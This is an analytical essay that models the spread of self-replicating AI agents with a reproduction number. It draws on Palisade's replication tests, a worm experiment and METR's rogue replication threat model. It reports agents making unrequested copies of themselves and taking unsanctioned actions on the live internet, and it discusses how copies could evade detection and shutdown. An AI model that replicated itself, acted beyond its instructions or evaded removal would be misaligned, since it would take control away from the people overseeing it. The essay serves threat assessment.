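Opus 4.6's 81% is the chance that one attempt, on one weakly defended machine, produces one working copy. How much harm a spreading agent does depends on how many copies exist later, which depends on whether they multiply faster than people remove them. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number R, which here is the average number of working copies that each copy produces before someone stops it. R is the basis of the main argument that harm can have a sharp threshold even where capability rises smoothly.

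### A smooth rise through a sharp line

The argument has five premises:

1. Defenders stop each copy after it has made about n attempts to replicate.
2. The attempts are independent, and each succeeds with the same probability p.
3. There is always another target.
4. Every copy is as able as the agent that made it.
5. Harm grows with the number of copies.

On these premises R = n × p, and each generation of copies is on average R times as large as the one before. The population dies out if R is below 1 and can grow exponentially if R is above 1. R crosses 1 when p crosses 1/n, so even a smooth rise in p can take the population from dying out to growing exponentially.

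If each copy gets five attempts, for example, the threshold is 20%. Three of the success rates from Palisade's test then work out as follows.

| Success rate | R | Average size of the tenth generation | Chance that one copy's line never dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B) | 0.95 | 0.6 copies | 0% |
| 33% (GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.65 | 150 copies | 67% |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.05 | 1.2 million copies | 98% |

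(Arithmetic. The five attempts are invented.)

The last column allows for luck, since a population with R above 1 can still die out if the first few copies fail. It assumes that the number of copies each one makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events. If s is the chance that a line survives, then

s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

because the line dies out only if none of the founder's copies starts a surviving line of its own. The solution is 31% at R = 1.2 and 80% at R = 2. Luck protects only against small releases. At R = 1.2, ten copies released together have a 98% chance that at least one line survives.

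Outbreaks also get larger as R approaches 1, so the threshold is less abrupt than "dies out" suggests. When R is under 1, one agent produces an average of R/(1 − R) descendants before its lineage ends: one at R = 0.5, four at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. Someone watching for outbreaks would see them last longer before one continued indefinitely.

If each copy makes five attempts to replicate, R, the average number of new copies it produces, rises from 1 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20% to 40%, a gain of about one logit. At the slope estimated for a single task and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gain takes two months, roughly the time between two releases. At METR's averaged slope of 0.6, it takes six months (my calculation). If the premises hold, harm can therefore change faster than the success rate.

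R is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, because averages add up either way. Correlated attempts do make outbreaks rarer, though the ones that survive are no smaller. Suppose a copy's five attempts all succeed or all fail together, perhaps because some installations are sound and others broken. At a success rate of 33%, R is still 1.65, but the line survives only 25% of the time, compared with 77% if the attempts are independent.

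### How many attempts defenders allow

Nobody has measured n. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make five attempts if defenders took two and a half to five hours to remove it. They also cite the security company Mandiant's finding that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder, which suggests that removal is much slower. A copy that worked around the clock for ten days could make 240 to 480 attempts, which would lower the critical success rate to between 0.2% and 0.4%. Every model that succeeded at all in Palisade's test scored far above that.

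Thresholds of 20% and 0.4% are 4.1 logits apart, almost the distance from 10% to 90%. Defenders' reaction time can therefore move the threshold about as far as one or two years of AI progress.

This kind of intruder would probably be detected in less than ten days. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told *The Guardian* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new victim would be very noisy. According to Futurism, he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less frightening result in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI, and that their agents moved the files in several different ways, so there is no single pattern to look for. Their reply is strongest for companies with powerful graphics processors, which matter most here,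 because those companies often move files of this size.

The estimate of 240 to 480 attempts also assumes that the agent has a suitable target for each one. If only one machine in a hundred were suitable (an invented figure), Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate would fall to 0.33% per attempt, and R would lie between 0.8 and 1.6. Uncertainty about the environment alone could therefore put R above or below 1 for the same model.

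### One success in many attempts

Repeated attempts also matter when a single success would be enough to cause harm, such as one copy escaping its developer's control. The chance of at least one success follows the pass@k formula. The table gives the success rates per attempt at which that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Attempts | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Width in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
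| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.69% | 2.3% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.069% | 0.23% | 3.1 |

(Arithmetic, assuming independent attempts.)

With a hundred attempts, at least one success becomes more likely than not 5.0 logits earlier than with one attempt, which is ten months on a single task and 30 months at the averaged slope. The rise from a 10% to a 90% chance shortens much less, from nine months to six on a single task. Adding more attempts eventually stops shortening it because, for small success rates, the chance of at least one success depends only on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. That product always has to grow 22-fold, or 3.1 logits, to take the chance from 10% to 90%.

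Allowing an agent many attempts therefore makes it dangerous earlier but does not turn a gradual rise into a jump. It also makes the danger harder to detect with a small number of test runs. At a success rate of 0.69%, an evaluator who runs a test ten times will see no successes 93% of the time, although an agent with a hundred attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Palisade's simulator

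Palisade published a simulator that extrapolates from its test results. The Decoder reports that the simulator uses the measured success rates and replication times, lets every copy replicate, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In this simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. The researchers call the result an upper limit because their tests used weak defences and named targets.

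A short calculation gives nearly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 in each of 16 rounds, to about 13,300. At a 33% success rate, the same 16 rounds give 96 copies, and at 6% they give two or three. The population grows at any success rate above zero because the calculation assumes that no defenders remove copies. The threshold in R exists only when someone removes copies.

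The need for processors and data transfers would also limit such an outbreak. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Opus installed in the tests, ran on two of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors and took up about 119 gigabytes. At that rate, thirteen thousand copies would occupy 26,000 processors on vulnerable machines and require transferring about 1.5 million gigabytes. Air and colleagues write that the share of internet-facing servers with suitable processors is still small, though models are shrinking and more companies are installing processors.

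Growth slows well before the targets run out. If copies already occupy a fraction of the targets, attempts on those targets are wasted and R falls by that fraction. An outbreak that starts with R = 1.65 stops growing when copies occupy 39% of the targets (1 − 1/1.65), and one that starts at R = 4.05 stops at 75%.

One experiment has measured spread on a finite network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later review, reports fifteen runs of seven days each. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines over about five generations.

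It reached half the network in about five days, doubling every 30 hours, which is over thirty times slower than in Palisade's simulation (arithmetic). It then slowed further, from about three new machines a day to two. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required, and expect defenders to have less time to respond as hardware improves. They also call their network a worst case, because every machine could reach every other, and think even basic segmentation would substantially limit the spread.

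Their design weakens the objection that a worm would need a powerful processor on every victim, because machines with a graphics processor did the reasoning for lightweight agents on machines without one. But the lightweight agents depend on those machines, which gives defenders more valuable points to attack than a population of complete copies would.

### Copies that are weaker than the original

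Palisade's later hops are the only direct evidence on whether copies replicate as well as the instances that made them. With five attempts per copy, Qwen3.5-122B's success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% give R = 0.95, 0.44 and 0.32. If the decline is real and not caused by differences between the targets, the population shrinks faster with each generation.

Estimating R also requires a stricter definition of success than the headline rates use, because a copy that answers requests but never attacks anything produces no descendants. In one variant of the test, the agent itself had to start its copy on the next attack, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, each copy would need 16 attempts for R to reach 1. Multiplying the 95% interval for the success rate (2% to 20%) by five attempts per copy gives an R between 0.1 and 1.0.

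The premise is false for Opus, because the copies it made were Qwen agents. If the simulator's first agent were Opus and every copy succeeded at Qwen's 19% rate, twelve hours would produce about 65 copies instead of 13,000 (calculated at the same 45 minutes per attempt). A copy of Opus's own weights might do far better, but an agent would first have to obtain those weights.

### Shutting a population down

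METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines what would follow if a population of AI agents became established, acquiring money and computing power for themselves and evading shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to a large scale, and concluded that authorities would probably struggle to shut them down once they ran on many hidden clusters of processors. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, went further in May 2026, telling *The Guardian* that the world was "rapidly approaching" a point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

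Defenders' task is somewhat easier because they don't have to find every copy at once. The population declines as soon as they push R below 1, which means preventing about 17% of the copying if R is 1.2, 39% if it is 1.65, and 75% if it is 4.05. If they got R down to 0.5, a population of 10,000 would fall below one copy on average after 14 generations. That would take one and a half to three days if each copy made five attempts, one after another, of 30 to 60 minutes each.

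This assumes that defenders eventually find each copy. In METR's hidden clusters they don't, so n becomes very large and R exceeds 1 at almost any success rate. METR's conclusion rests on reasoning about a scenario, and how strong it is depends on how well agents could hide computing on that scale, which no test described here has measured. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* takes a position between the two, that a widely distributed worm might keep running after the loss of its original operator, but that isolating machines, revoking credentials and patching would still cut its routes.

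An agent that pays for its computers is limited by income instead. According to Air and colleagues, the hardware for the smaller Qwen models rents for one to two dollars an hour, so each copy would have to earn 24 to 48 dollars a day to cover its own cost, and more to pay for another. A small improvement in earnings could raise its R above 1, just as a small improvement in hacking could.

### Why harm may still rise gradually

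So far n has been a single number, but networks differ in how quickly someone notices an intruder. If the defenders of five networks stop a copy after 2, 5, 20, 100 and 500 attempts, the critical success rates are 50%, 20%, 5%, 1% and 0.2%, a spread of 6.2 logits. A steadily improving agent would reach the lowest of these rates about a year before the highest on the single-task slope, and about three years before it on the averaged slope (arithmetic). Total harm would therefore climb over one to three years, even though each network has a sharp threshold. Similarly, sudden gains on single METR tasks could average out to a shallow curve.

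The averaging is imperfect because the networks are connected. Copies established in the weakest network could use it as a base for attempts on the others, and those attempts would add to n. That possibility is also the best answer to Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert. Qubit's Hungarian report *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le* (2026) relays his view that, because the weaknesses in Palisade's test were planted, there is no realistic danger yet to secure company networks or banks. He may well be right about banks, but a replicating population doesn't need them if enough poorly defended machines exist elsewhere.

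Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs. This objection holds for the largest models, but Guan's worm spread on a vulnerable network using a model that ran on one processor. The objection still suggests that harm would rise gradually, because the agents that can spread widely would at first be much weaker than the best ones, and each copy could do more damage as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

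Defences can also improve while the models do. If defenders halve the number of attempts a copy gets each time its success rate doubles, R stays the same. Guan and colleagues recommend automated patching and AI-assisted searches for weaknesses. Their prototype could exploit weaknesses within hours of disclosure, so slow patching would lose much of the benefit.

### The gap between tests and real work

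All the success rates used for R come from tests, and success in practice may be much lower. Naam makes the most detailed case for this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, where he found the gaps of more than thirtyfold between predicted and real horizons at OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI gap remains even after he raised the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. He attributes the gaps partly to benchmark builders' preference for tasks a machine can score, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work.

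Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (2025) also points out that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI across different kinds of work. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds, the best systems that year scored a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people.

Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the particular problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three- to fourfold would remain, or about two doublings. Naam also concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, or about two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A constant gap therefore only delays the crossing of a threshold,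 but Naam believes the gap is widening, which would also slow progress toward it.

For replication, 80% is also the wrong standard. An agent with five attempts per copy needs a success rate of 20%, and one with hundreds needs less than 1%. Against these lower thresholds, OpenAI's data are less reassuring, since its agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research assignments by October 2026.

The breakdown by type of work is a better argument for caution. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. OpenAI gives 35% for launching training runs and the 25% already mentioned for writing code for systems that run models. Replication depends on related skills. In Palisade's test, Opus 4.6 delivered 35 sets of weights and got a responding copy from 29 of them. If it got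 a responding copy from only 25% of delivered sets on unfamiliar real machines, its overall success rate would be 24%, and five attempts per copy would give R = 1.2 instead of 4.05 (arithmetic). Writing software to run models is harder than starting an existing program, so 25% is probably too low. Even at 25%, the population would have a 31% chance of surviving.

### Whether the agents would try

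The calculations assume that every copy tries to replicate whenever it can. If a copy uses only a tenth of its opportunities, R falls to a tenth of its value. This propensity to replicate varies independently of ability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models operational tasks, such as keeping an overloaded service running, without telling them to replicate. On the overloaded-service task, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both created working copies of themselves in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than the task required in every trial, 66 in total, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded the requirement.

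Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions outside such simulations too. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes an AISI incident report on cyber tests in late July, run with the models' safety filters off. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, none of which succeeded. If each of the 19 counts as one independent attempt on a real target, the true success rate could still be as high as 15% (arithmetic). That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Neither case involved agents spreading copies of themselves.

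Watkins worries more about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks than about agents that act on their own. When a criminal directs the agent, the propensity factor is close to one.
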